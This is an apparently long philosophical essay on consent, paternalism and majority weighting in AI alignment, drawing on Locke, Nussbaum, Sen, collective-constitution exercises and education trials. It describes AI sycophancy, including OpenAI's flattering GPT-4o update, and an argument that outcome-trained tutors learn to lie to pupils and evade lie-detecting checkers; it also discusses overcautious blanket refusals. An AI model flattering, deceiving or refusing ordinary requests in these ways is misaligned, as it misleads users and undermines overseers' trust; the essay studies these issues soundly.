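Tacit consent comes from silence or from carrying on as before. John Locke argued in 1689 that anyone who even travels on a country's highways tacitly consents to its government. David Hume objected that we might as well say a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by staying, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher A. John Simmons set out the conditions under which silence counts as consent. The person must know that her consent is at issue, have time and an easy way to object, and not face terrible consequences for objecting. Most people who keep using a chatbot after its developer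 rewrites the rules don't meet the first condition, because they never hear about the change.

Hypothetical consent is what a person would agree to if she knew more or if the negotiation were fair. Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Someone who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before learning its value, doesn't have to sell it at that price on Wednesday. Hypothetical consent can still be evidence that an arrangement is reasonable. It matters most when people can't be asked, as with an unconscious patient, and is a poor substitute for actual consent when they can answer and are refusing.

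### Preferring and permitting

Preference satisfaction can still require people's consent, even though they supply the preferences themselves. Consent is something a person does to give someone else permission, and ranking one option above another in her head doesn't do that. A patient can prefer an operation to a course of pills, for example, but the surgeon still has to ask before operating.

In RLHF, companies hire raters and tell them what to look for, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that raters are judging whether an answer is good of its kind, so their choices derive from the standard in the instructions. A rater may mark a cautious answer as less harmful while privately preferring the other one. Most users are not raters, and neither group chose the training objective, so neither can have authorised it by comparing answers.

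A harder case is a competent adult who understands the standard and rejects it. A city might require residents to use an AI adviser to apply for housing, benefits and evening classes, and one resident, Nadia, might think the adviser's aim is wrong. If it aims to satisfy preferences, she might object that people's wants are a poor guide and that it should hold them to their promises. The adviser can largely accommodate her by treating her wish to be held to her own promises as another preference. Few other standards could accommodate her so easily. But she also objects to how it treats her neighbours, and there it can only count her view alongside everyone else's preferences, which is the method she rejects.

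### Acceptance, control and public reason

Joseph Chan holds that political authority rests on service to the people and their willing acceptance, and he values elections for the same two things. On this view, Nadia's refusal doesn't defeat the adviser's authority, because acceptance is an attitude of the people as a whole and doesn't require each member's permission. Chan also proposes an unelected second chamber of parliament, partly to give the talented and virtuous more influence. Wall, in a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that people are more likely to accept such a chamber where Confucian ethics values deference. That should worry anyone who wants to apply the theory to AI, because an adviser that talks to half a city every day could help produce the acceptance that is supposed to authorise it.

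Chan owes Nadia reasons that she can accept without being a Confucian. In *Perfectionism, Political Justification, and Confucianism*, Mang doubts that Chan can supply them for distinctively Confucian values. Most people can agree that deep personal relationships make a life better. It is much less clear why anyone who doesn't already favour Confucianism should accept filial piety, which requires more than mutual respect and parental care. Chan replies that people of different backgrounds can debate and revise such values until they become widely acceptable. Mang answers that nobody can know in advance that the debate will end that way, so the state can't promote the values yet. On this argument, the adviser could help Nadia keep up her friendships but couldn't press her to move in with her parents.

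Another perfectionist, Collis Tahzib, would count citizens as reasonable only if they accept moral, intellectual and artistic excellence as goods. Nadia's objection would then need no answer. Mang thinks this risks arguing in a circle, and he seems to be right, because everyone's consent to a standard means little if anyone who withholds it is disqualified.

Marx would ask who controls the adviser. In *The Civil War in France* (1871) he praised the Paris Commune, where the city's wards elected their councillors and could recall them at short notice. A city that followed this model would let residents, and the clerks who work with the adviser, choose the adviser's aim and dismiss anyone who ran it badly. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) makes a related distinction between alignment and collective control, which also depends on who takes part at each stage, which design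 decisions are open to them, and how much their input changes the outcome.

Nadia would get a vote but might be outvoted, and being outvoted isn't consenting. She could still campaign to reverse the decision, an option Chan's theory doesn't guarantee her. Meanwhile, the winners could dismiss her objection as a symptom of her position. Marx's account of alienation carries the same danger.

Amartya Sen relies on public reasoning. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he asks whether a claim survives open discussion, including criticism from people far away who don't share local prejudices. He doesn't require unanimity, or even agreement on what an ideal society would be, because people can often agree that one arrangement is worse than another. Nadia is entitled to a hearing and an answer, and she can reopen the matter when she has something new to say. But Sen doesn't provide a rule for when the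 discussion has gone on long enough. The city has to switch the adviser on at some point, and whoever picks that date has some of the power Sen wanted to leave to the public.

Martha Nussbaum argues that her list of capabilities could become the object of what Rawls calls an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies each accept the list for their own reasons. She doesn't claim that they all accept it now. The list is easier to accept because it protects options that people can choose not to use. In Nussbaum's example, the Amish can support a right to vote although many of them believe they shouldn't use it. If Nadia has no interest in play or politics, she doesn't have to take up those options.

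The case is harder when someone thinks other people shouldn't have an option, for instance that girls shouldn't study. Nussbaum would keep education on her list anyway, so the consensus she has in mind is among people who accept one another's equal dignity. This is hypothetical consent with a condition on whose consent counts. It resembles Tahzib's move but is easier to defend, because someone who denies girls' equal standing has a weak claim to veto their schooling. Nussbaum's reply works less well against someone who accepts everyone's dignity but thinks ten items are too many.

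### Norms that the parties negotiate

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues start from agreement, proposing that the people with a stake in each kind of AI system negotiate the norms for its role. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, for example, and an assistant would avoid abusive language. The stakeholders wouldn't have to agree on a single ranking of all possible outcomes. They think this is politically realistic because it lets largely self-interested parties gain from cooperating and doesn't depend on a benevolent developer. They also suggest that mutual gain may not be enough, and that the norms should be ones that no party could reasonably reject.

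Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose two fallbacks for when the parties can't agree. A system that barely affects outsiders can follow its own user's goals, so Nadia could have a private adviser for her evening classes. That won't work for the housing queue, where helping one applicant can hurt another. In such cases they let a system follow norms the parties would hypothetically agree to, so Dworkin's objection applies again.

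Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, try to make this practical. Real negotiations are slow, so they would have an AI system choose among cheaper approximations. It could bring people together to bargain, simulate the bargain they would reach, or apply a rule that summarises earlier bargains. One way they score an arrangement x is by multiplying everybody's gains:

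Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δuₙ(x)

Here Δu is what a person gains compared with not cooperating. The system picks the method with the highest expected product after subtracting the cost of using it. Suppose Ana and Ben share a tutor's time. One timetable gains Ana 8 and Ben 1, and another gains each of them 4. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum is higher for the first timetable (9 against 8), but the product is higher for the second (16 against 8). Multiplying all of Ana's utilities by ten would still leave the second with the higher product, so the product needs no common scale for comparing people. That advantage disappears once the system subtracts costs, because the size of the product then matters as well as the order.

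The formula also requires something like consent. If Nadia gains nothing, the product is zero however much everyone else gains. Two losses would multiply to a positive number, so the formula only makes sense for arrangements that leave nobody worse off, which is how Levine and colleagues define a contract. But Nadia's gain depends on her alternatives, so this veto protects people least when they have none. If residents have no other way to apply for housing, almost any adviser leaves them better off than no adviser.

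Levine and colleagues tested the idea by prompting four language models to reason in different ways about 240 situations an AI agent might face. In the hard half, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved. In one kind of case, an agent must decide whether to open a protected file whose owner, a research collaborator, can't be reached. Models told to follow rules did well on the easy cases and poorly on the hard ones. Simulating a negotiation gave nearly perfect results but used the most computation. Letting the model choose its method fell in between.

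The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, so the experiment measures agreement with the researchers and doesn't show that any real owner would have said yes. Another of their examples is stronger because it involves actual consent. A town bans noise after 10 p.m., but every affected neighbour has agreed to a New Year's Eve party. An AI system that knew this could recognise an exception to the rule.

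### Asking the public

Several developers have asked people directly. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented exercise, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran in 2023. The two organizations recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, after screening out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant or offensive entries, 275 statements remained.

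Software sorted the voters into two opinion groups. Each statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it, multiplied by the estimated share of the other. A statement that 86% of each group supported would score 0.74, while one with 98% support in one group and 60% in the other would score 0.59. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution at the time, which put the cut-off at 0.723.

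The two constitutions overlapped by about half. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues then trained one model on each constitution, keeping everything else the same. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions they tested and did about as well as the other at language and mathematics.

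This was a careful way to find out what people think, but it was a weak form of consent. The participants knew that their rules would train a chatbot, but the researchers chose the sample, the 21 opening statements and the cut-off, and left the model to settle conflicts between principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. That is a little unfair as a description of the scoring, since either group could block a statement, but an individual like Nadia could not.

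In OpenAI's later exercise, *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts. They agreed about 80% of the time with a model that ranked the same answers by the Model Spec, the company's published rules. Participants reviewed examples rather than the document itself, so this agreement doesn't show that they consented to be governed by it. Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside. It acknowledges that it didn't check the final proposals with the participants.

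The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that companies have explored democratic methods but don't seem to have meaningfully adopted them. In *Living constitutions* (2026), Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues suggest judging such exercises by Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of participation, which separates consulting citizens from giving them power that binds the people in charge. OpenAI's exercise was consultation, which is fine as long as nobody calls it authorisation.

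Beltoft and colleagues propose a national AI constitution, with Denmark as the example. A deliberative body would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. Contested provisions would include the minority's wording beside the majority's, with equal standing, so that disagreements wouldn't be presented as consensus. In their simulations, the constitution stayed stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three quarters of the body's seats went to people acting in good faith. But someone has to fill those seats first, and they accept that no founding process can begin with the authority it needs, because only the founding would create that authority.

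### When a government or a company decides

China's government has written a view of the common good into its AI rules. In April 2023 its internet regulator proposed requiring AI-generated content to embody "core socialist values", according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China seeks to regulate AI technology, demands content reflect core socialist values* (2023). These are twelve official values, including harmony, freedom and patriotism. The final rule, the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect that August and requires both providers and users to "uphold" them. It covers services for the public in mainland China and exempts research that the public can't use. Officials can suspend services that refuse to correct violations and take technical measures against foreign services that don't comply.

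A later national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), quantifies the rule by requiring at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks. State bodies, research institutes, universities and companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, drafted the standard.

Both documents generally require developers to get people's permission to train on their personal information, but neither requires their permission for the values. Users may report a service that breaks the rules, but the rules give them no way to challenge the values themselves. A defender could say that a government speaks for its people and that most of them accept these values. Perhaps most do, but the rule also bans content that harms the nation's image or incites the overturning of the socialist system, and silence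 is weak evidence of acceptance where objecting is risky. Chan's second condition would therefore be very hard to check, and Marx's demand for control from below clearly goes unmet, despite the values' name.

Companies that write their own model rules are the private counterpart. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Spec an evolving document that outsiders can read, criticise and help improve. Laukkonen and colleagues go further and say that published rules like these work like living social contracts. That is generous, since users never negotiated the rules. Publication does let people know what they might object to, which tacit consent requires. Unlike someone subject to a national rule, an unhappy customer can also usually switch to a competitor, though a nurse whose hospital has bought only one chatbot has less choice. A government at least claims to act for a particular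 public, whereas Beltoft and colleagues complain that companies design their rules for use everywhere and so are "fully accountable nowhere".

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. The assembly would avoid the companies' and governments' conflicts of interest, but it would need some other source of power to make them obey.

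### Who can say yes for a pupil?

The million pupils with the tutoring program can't authorise its target by using it. Most are children, and school is compulsory, so their silence meets none of Simmons's conditions for consent. Their star ratings aren't consent either, for the same reason that raters' clicks aren't.

The pupils' parents can consent, but they won't all agree, and one shared tutor can't have a different aim for each family. A parent who understands the tutor's standard and rejects it is in Nadia's position. Under Chan's theory, the school system would have to give her reasons that don't depend on a doctrine she rejects and show that the tutor serves the pupils. Under Marx's, she would have a vote, along with the teachers, and the power to remove whoever runs the program. Sen would want families who speak the minority language to have their say before the system settles on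 one language. Nussbaum would be firmer with her than with an adult who objects only for herself, because Nussbaum accepts that children may have to learn certain things to have real options later.

The tutor will help form the adults its pupils become, which weakens the appeal of relying on hypothetical consent, such as what the pupils would endorse at thirty. They could be grateful even for a program that taught them to expect little.

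So the decision has to rest with a body that can act for children and that other people can remove. An elected school board is the natural candidate because it often already has a say in the curriculum. It could adopt the tutor's standard for a fixed term, publish the objections alongside it, and fund a human tutor for families who still refuse. Older pupils could sit on the panel that drafts the standard. People Powered's *Who Should Decide the Future of AI?* reports that six universities have let students help make their AI rules, although university students are mostly adults and chose to enrol. A company could still write the first draft, but it couldn't change the standard without going back to the board.

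## When may an AI refuse or redirect what a person wants?

Even if a school board decides what its tutoring program is for, a twelve-year-old will still ask it for the answer to question 4. The program then has to give her the answer, redirect her, or refuse.

### Checking, overruling and declining

Suppose a man of fifty asks a chatbot to plan a ten-day water-only fast.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft from hard paternalism. Under soft paternalism, we interfere only to find out whether a choice is informed and voluntary, or to stop one that isn't. In John Stuart Mill's classic example from *On Liberty*, a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. We may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall in the river. Mill would let him cross once he knows the danger, but a hard paternalist would still hold him back.

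If a man asked for a ten-day fasting plan, a softly paternalistic chatbot would ask whether he takes medicine for diabetes, tell him what the fast could do to him, and then write the plan if he still wanted it. Under hard paternalism, the chatbot would try to stop him even if he understood the risks, perhaps by giving him a milder diet and calling it a fast.

A chatbot could also decline. This usually imposes less on the man, since he can look elsewhere. Declining comes closer to interference when he has no alternative, as with an adviser that a city requires its residents to use. If he wants the plan for his teenage daughter, a refusal isn't paternalism, because it protects her rather than him.

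The mislabelled diet gives the man more than a refusal would, but it wrongs him more because he could work around a refusal but not a substitution he doesn't know about.

### The widows who said they were well

Martha Nussbaum's argument from adaptive preferences challenges soft paternalism's assumption that no one should interfere with an informed and voluntary choice. *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (Terlazzo, 2014) recounts Nussbaum's conversations with women in Andhra Pradesh who had no electricity, teachers or bus service. They didn't think this was bad, because they had never known anything else.

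Amartya Sen often makes the same point with figures from 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine. That year, 48.5% of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of widows, although the widows were more malnourished. A health service that assigned doctors according to complaints would have favoured the widowers.

Jon Elster had explained such preferences by how they form, as when a fox who can't reach the grapes decides, without noticing it, that they are sour. Nussbaum thinks this explanation is too broad. A child who stops wanting to fly like a bird has also adapted to reality, perhaps just as unconsciously, and nobody wants to correct him. In her view the widows' case is different because everyone has a right to expect health. So we need an account of the central goods before we can tell which preferences to distrust.

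Critics reply that this treats oppressed people as defective choosers. Serene Khader points out that a widow who gives her food to her children may be rational, since she may care about them more than about herself, or expect to depend on them in old age. Elizabeth Barnes worries that if disability counts as lacking a central capability, disabled people's testimony that their lives are good will be treated as a symptom of adaptive preferences. Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, adds that the consensus behind Nussbaum's list can look circular, because people seem to qualify for the consensus by valuing what is on the list.

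Begon still thinks the approach can be saved by separating two claims that critics treat as one. The first is that a preference is irrational and a poor guide to the person's own good, as with a kidnap victim who doesn't want to be released. The second is that a preference is a poor guide to what society owes the person. Even if the widow judged her situation correctly, her contentment would be no reason to send the doctor to somebody else.

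This reply works, but it also limits what the argument permits an AI system to do. A hospital's scheduling system has good reason to ignore satisfaction scores when it allocates appointments, but a chatbot has no comparable reason to refuse a widow who asks how to stretch a meal so that her children get most of it. Her preference may be the best evidence of what she should do tonight, even though it reveals little about what she is owed.

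Khader keeps the concept of adaptive preferences, and Ingrid Robeyns quotes her definition in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. By this definition, a preference is adaptive if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and we think she wouldn't have formed it in better ones. Khader also warns that outsiders can blame a person's psychology when the obstacle is in her surroundings, miss a trade-off she is making, or fail to recognise an unfamiliar way of flourishing.

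A chatbot could easily make all three mistakes. If a cleaner tells it she isn't interested in a course for supervisors, it might infer that she has learned to expect too little, when the last bus may leave before the class ends, or she may want her evenings with her son, or she may like cleaning and hate the idea of managing people. A development worker in her town could at least check the bus timetable. Khader recommends that the outsider talk with the person to find out how the preference affects her life, and then look for a way forward with her. A chatbot can do a little of this by asking why she isn't interested and mentioning that the course also runs on Saturdays. If she still says no, it should drop the subject.

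The evidence that people adapt their preferences to their circumstances is mixed, which is another reason for restraint. Robeyns cites a British cohort study in which Tania Burchardt found that young people's aspirations depended on their social background. But she also quotes David Clark's conclusion that the evidence on adaptation in poor countries gives the theory only limited support.

### An option she can leave alone

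Nussbaum asks governments to secure capabilities (what people are able to do) rather than functionings (what they actually do), so people may leave an option unused. Similarly, the chatbot makes sure that the cleaner knows about the course and could get a place, but doesn't push the cleaner to enrol.

Terlazzo agrees that this shows people one kind of respect, because they can live by their own convictions. But she thinks people are also owed recognition as authorities on their own good. A state that publishes a list of what makes a life fully human tells anyone who disagrees that she is mistaken about her own life, even if it never coerces her. Terlazzo contrasts this with the American rule that each state has two senators, which many people dislike but which doesn't imply that they have made a moral error.

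Much the same holds for refusals. If the service says "This service doesn't write plans for fasts longer than three days," it is stating a rule, which the man may think is silly. If it says "You deserve to treat your body better than this," it judges him when it has almost no information about his life.

Leaving options open also has a weakness, because people don't always decline them freely. Robeyns explains that someone may have a real opportunity but believe it isn't for people like her. A system that tracks only what she could do will record her refusal as a free choice. Burchardt found that among British sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. Information alone may not help such a teenager much, but encouragement might, and it is far less intrusive than overruling her.

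Nussbaum separates the capacities people are born with from the abilities they develop. Nearly every baby has the capacity to learn to read, but a six-year-old given a book has to practise before she can read it. Practising is a functioning, something a person actually does. An AI tutor designed only to expand what a pupil will be free to do at thirty therefore has to get her to do certain things at twelve, even when she doesn't want to.

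### Two Confucian answers

Confucians disagree about how far to interfere with adults' choices. Joseph Chan's perfectionism is moderate, and Mang notes that moderate perfectionists don't try to promote the good life by force. They favour measures such as subsidising museums and teaching people about the harms of drugs. A chatbot that followed this approach could warn the fasting man, suggest he see a doctor and make the safer plan easier to follow, but it wouldn't block him.

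*Hard Paternalism and Confucian Familism* (2024) argues that hard paternalism is preferable to soft because voluntariness is so difficult and controversial to assess. It also argues that a person's life and identity are inseparable from the family's, so a man who damages his health also harms his wife, parents and children. On this view, stopping him protects them, which is consistent even with Mill's principle that we may interfere with people only to prevent harm to others.

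Mill anticipated the familist argument. He accepted that people who harm themselves can seriously affect those close to them, and he thought others could step in when someone breaks a definite obligation, such as supporting his children. Without such a limit, the argument would justify far too much interference. Parents suffer when a daughter marries a man they dislike or takes a job abroad, but that doesn't entitle them, or a chatbot acting for them, to stop her. A chatbot would also have to guess what the family wants from the account of one member, who is sometimes asking for advice because of the family.

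The point about voluntariness is stronger, particularly for software that receives only text and can't detect a slurred voice or lack of sleep. The sensible response is usually to ask another question, because a needless question wastes half a minute, while a blanket refusal fails every competent adult who asks. But a fixed refusal is reasonable when a mistake could be fatal and many of those asking may be in crisis, as with requests for methods of suicide. A soft paternalist can defend this refusal too, because the system can't tell who is in crisis.

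### What happens when people get what they ask for

This question matters because fulfilling requests can hurt people, and the best evidence of that comes from a trial at a Turkish high school. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; final version in PNAS, 2025) tested two versions of a mathematics tutor on nearly 1,000 pupils there. According to PsyPost, the trial ran in autumn 2023 in about fifty classrooms, with pupils from the ninth to the eleventh grade. Its four ninety-minute sessions covered about 15% of the term's curriculum.

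In the first part of each session, pupils worked on practice problems. A control group had only textbooks and notes. Another group also had GPT Base, an ordinary chat window running GPT-4, which was instructed to help the pupil with the problem and do as she asked. The last group had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but gave hints instead of full solutions. Then everyone put the resources away and took an exam alone.

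| | Practice score compared with control | Exam score compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | about the same |

These differences are relative, so if the control group had averaged 60 marks in the exam, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50. The way pupils used the tools may explain the gap. In the conversation logs, Bastani and colleagues found that pupils with GPT Base often asked for solutions and copied them, while pupils with GPT Tutor more often asked for help or tried an answer themselves. The pupils who copied didn't notice that they were learning less, and Knowledge at Wharton reports that even high achievers were too optimistic about how much they had learned. A company that had asked pupils to rate the program would not have discovered the problem.

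The experiment provides good evidence against handing out answers but more limited evidence for withholding them. GPT Tutor also contained material from the teachers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refusing to give answers. The exam came right after practice, so the results don't show what happened by the end of the year. The guardrails also prevented a loss in the exam without producing a gain, since pupils with GPT Tutor did no better than pupils with a textbook.

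*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (March 2026) reports a somewhat more hopeful result from AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students. The program barred the AI from doing the students' work and had it focus on strategy and reflection. Used this way, the AI could help students learn to manage their own studying. The study calls for longer follow-up and says that the educational value may depend less on the model than on the teaching design around it.

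Adults lose skills as well. Bastani and colleagues mention that the American aviation regulator advised pilots to use the autopilot less, so they could still fly when it failed. An airline can require its pilots to fly manually because other people's lives depend on them. The same argument doesn't justify making a retired engineer do his tax return by hand.

### Agreement on demand

Harm from personal advice is harder to see because there is no exam to reveal it. The main worry is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did.

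For one test in their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had ruled against the writer in every case, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of conversation with either a sycophantic or a more balanced model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Yet participants rated the two kinds of answer about equally objective, according to Fortune (2026).

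That last finding helps defenders of informed preferences. Participants liked the flattering answers partly because they seem to have thought the answers were fair. Someone who wants an impartial opinion and unknowingly gets a biased one hasn't had her preference satisfied, even if she rates the answer highly. So the study is strong evidence against training on immediate ratings, but much weaker evidence against preference satisfaction as a target.

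Correcting sycophancy often isn't paternalism. If a man decides not to apologise to his sister, she is one of the people left worse off. And if a model has no grounds for thinking he is right, it doesn't deprive him of anything he was entitled to by declining to say so.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company accidentally released a sycophantic model in April 2025. On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they started to restore the old version, which took about a day.

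OpenAI thinks several changes in the update combined to make the model more sycophantic. One was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The model had done well on automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update because the users had liked it.

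The model passed a test of preference satisfaction but failed by OpenAI's own standards within days. OpenAI has since said it will treat such behaviour as a reason to stop a launch, even when user tests look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Because this still measures satisfaction, only later, it would detect the harm to a user who regrets the impulsive resignation the chatbot encouraged, but not to one who never finds out he was wrong about his sister.

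Evidence on longer use is thinner. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed personal advice from AI but were no better off. In a four-week randomised trial with 981 people, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that those who used a chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers had not assigned people to heavy use, so loneliness may be a cause of heavy use as much as a result of it. Cutting a lonely person off might make things worse.

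### The lie that helps

If training on approval is a bad idea, the obvious alternative is to train on results. Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan, whose workshop paper *Position* proposes minimum standards for AI, favour this where results are observable, but they also see a risk. People tend to overrate their own abilities and prospects, and these illusions often help them keep going. For example, a patient who has too much faith in a treatment is more likely to stick to it. A system trained purely on outcomes would therefore learn to tell people useful lies. Kazeev and Phan call sycophancy and paternalism mirror images, since a sycophantic system deceives people to win their approval and a paternalistic one deceives them to improve their results.

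They give no experiment showing that a model has learned this, but the logic is sound. Suppose a tutor is graded on how many of its pupils pass. If 60 out of 100 struggling pupils will pass when it gives an honest forecast, and 70 when it tells them all that they are nearly there, it will lie to get the extra 10 passes.

Suppose an AI tutor is scored on how many pupils pass, and 70 would pass if it lied to the class but only 60 if it were honest. Its developer could subtract points for each lie. With a penalty of 5 passes, lying still scores higher, 65 to 60. With a penalty of 15, honesty scores higher, 60 to 55, but a more inspiring lie that got 80 pupils through would score 65. Kazeev and Phan therefore want honesty to be a constraint, so the system may choose only among honest answers, however well a lie would work. If no honest answer will do, it can decline.

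A constraint on lying is the right structure, but it is hard to build. In training, a developer can penalise only the lies a checker detects, so the intended constraint can become a penalty that the gains from lying outweigh. If the checker catches one lie in five, a penalty of 15 averages only 3 per lie, and the tutor goes back to lying. The penalty would have to exceed 50 to deter even the original lie. Training would also favour the lies the checker misses.

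The other difficulty is deciding what counts as honest. Kazeev and Phan let the system choose its framing and emphasis and decide when to bring something up, as an honest doctor would. They also allow some spin, because users would abandon an assistant that refused to write a sales pitch, but they rule out made-up testimonials. The tutor, though, could truthfully tell a pupil that three people with marks like hers passed last year and leave out the seven who failed. Kazeev and Phan's definition of honesty excludes "strategically incomplete" answers, so this one should fail, yet it is hard to say how it differs from the emphasis they allow. They propose checking the confidence a model expresses against its internal probabilities, which could expose a false forecast but wouldn't show that the tutor had omitted the seven who failed.

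A sales pitch is a poor guide anyway, because the person who asks for one knows it is a pitch, while the pupil thinks she is getting a forecast. A better test is whether she would feel misled if she learned how the tutor had chosen its words. A doctor would usually pass this test if he left the worst statistics for the second appointment but answered truthfully if the patient asked for them at the first.

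An honest system can still be paternalistic, for example by nagging people or refusing their requests. But its honesty lets people object or go elsewhere, and the man with the mislabelled diet couldn't do either.

### What companies tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets a strict standard of honesty that rules out white lies and false impressions created by true statements or selective framing. It also directs Claude to care about users' long-term well-being without being paternalistic. When someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally lean towards respecting their choice. The constitution allows people to rely on Claude if they would endorse that reliance on reflection, so Claude should write the code for someone who wants working code, but teach someone who has said they want to learn programming.

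OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, and its first version, from 2024, includes an example almost identical to the pupil's case. A developer has set the model up as a mathematics tutor that gives hints but not answers, and the user tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep guiding the user step by step. The example illustrates that a developer's instructions outrank a user's, so the model would have given finished answers if the developer had asked for them. The outcome depends on the developer's instructions rather than on what the user would endorse, which is Anthropic's test.

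Anderson and colleagues would let users decide. They want every provider to offer an optional mode aimed at long-term well-being, in which the user can choose a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The coach must give brief reasons based on the user's own goals, and the user can always overrule it or switch it off. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly distinguish "consented guidance", in which people authorise a system to hold them to their higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals.

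This deals with most of the paternalism, because an adult who chooses a coach has agreed to be coached. Anderson and colleagues admit that defaults and labels will still steer people. A bigger problem is that the people who most need the coach may never choose it. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the flattering AI and didn't recognise that it was flattering them. So the ordinary mode needs some protection too, and avoiding unearned agreement is the least intrusive kind, because users can still ask for anything.

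### Question 4

Unlike the fasting man, the pupil who wants a finished answer is twelve, and Mill's principle exempts children. She also needs the practice in order to have choices later. If the school board has approved the approach, hard paternalism is justified here, and the tutor may withhold the answer even when the pupil knows exactly what she is asking for.

Withholding an answer is not always right, so an AI tutor should first find out why the student is asking. If she solved question 3 without help and question 4 is the same with different numbers, withholding the answer teaches her nothing. If she has been bottom of the class for years and has stopped expecting to understand, a bare refusal will confirm her belief that she can't, and an easier first step would help her more. If she is ill and the worksheet is due in ten minutes, she needs an extension, which only her teacher can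 give.

The tutor should also be open about what it is doing. It can say that it knows the answer but wants her to try the first line, and explain that pupils who copied answers in practice did worse on their own. It shouldn't pretend to be stuck, or promise her that she will pass if it doesn't expect her to. After a real attempt or two it should show her the full solution, because a worked example also teaches. Her teacher should be able to release the answer sooner.

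A fifty-year-old nurse who is retraining and uses the same tutoring program in the evenings should get the same explanation, but only once. If she then asks for the answer, the program should give it to her.

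## What happens to people whose interests differ from the majority's?

A tutoring program can give a retraining nurse an answer that suits her without taking anything from anyone else. Training is harder when one program has to serve pupils with different needs, because the developers must decide how much weight to give each pupil's needs. Developers who pool ratings often make that decision without noticing.

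### Sixty against forty

Suppose 100 pupils compare two explanations of an algebra problem. Explanation A is in the language that most of them speak at home. Explanation B also gives the key terms in a minority language. Sixty pupils find A slightly tidier and gain 1 unit of benefit from it over B. The other forty can barely follow A and gain 10 units from B over A. The total benefit is 60 units if everyone gets A and 400 if everyone gets B.

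If each pupil picks the answer that is better for her, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The reward gap that predicts this is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in A's favour. The gap would be the same if the forty who prefer B gained 1,000 from it, because a click shows which answer a pupil prefers but not how much the choice matters to her. If a tutor starts by giving each answer half the time and is trained with a penalty weight of 0.2, it ends up giving A 88% of the time.

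Clicks reveal more when people are inconsistent. If the pupils followed the noisy-choice formula with β at 1, the sixty would pick A only 73% of the time because they hardly care, while the forty would almost always pick B. B would then win 56% of the comparisons. This helps the minority, but it is a weak safeguard because it depends on the majority clicking carelessly.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a similar example. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income Americans pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. Most users gain slightly, but some poorer students never find out how they could afford college.

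### A voting rule that nobody chose

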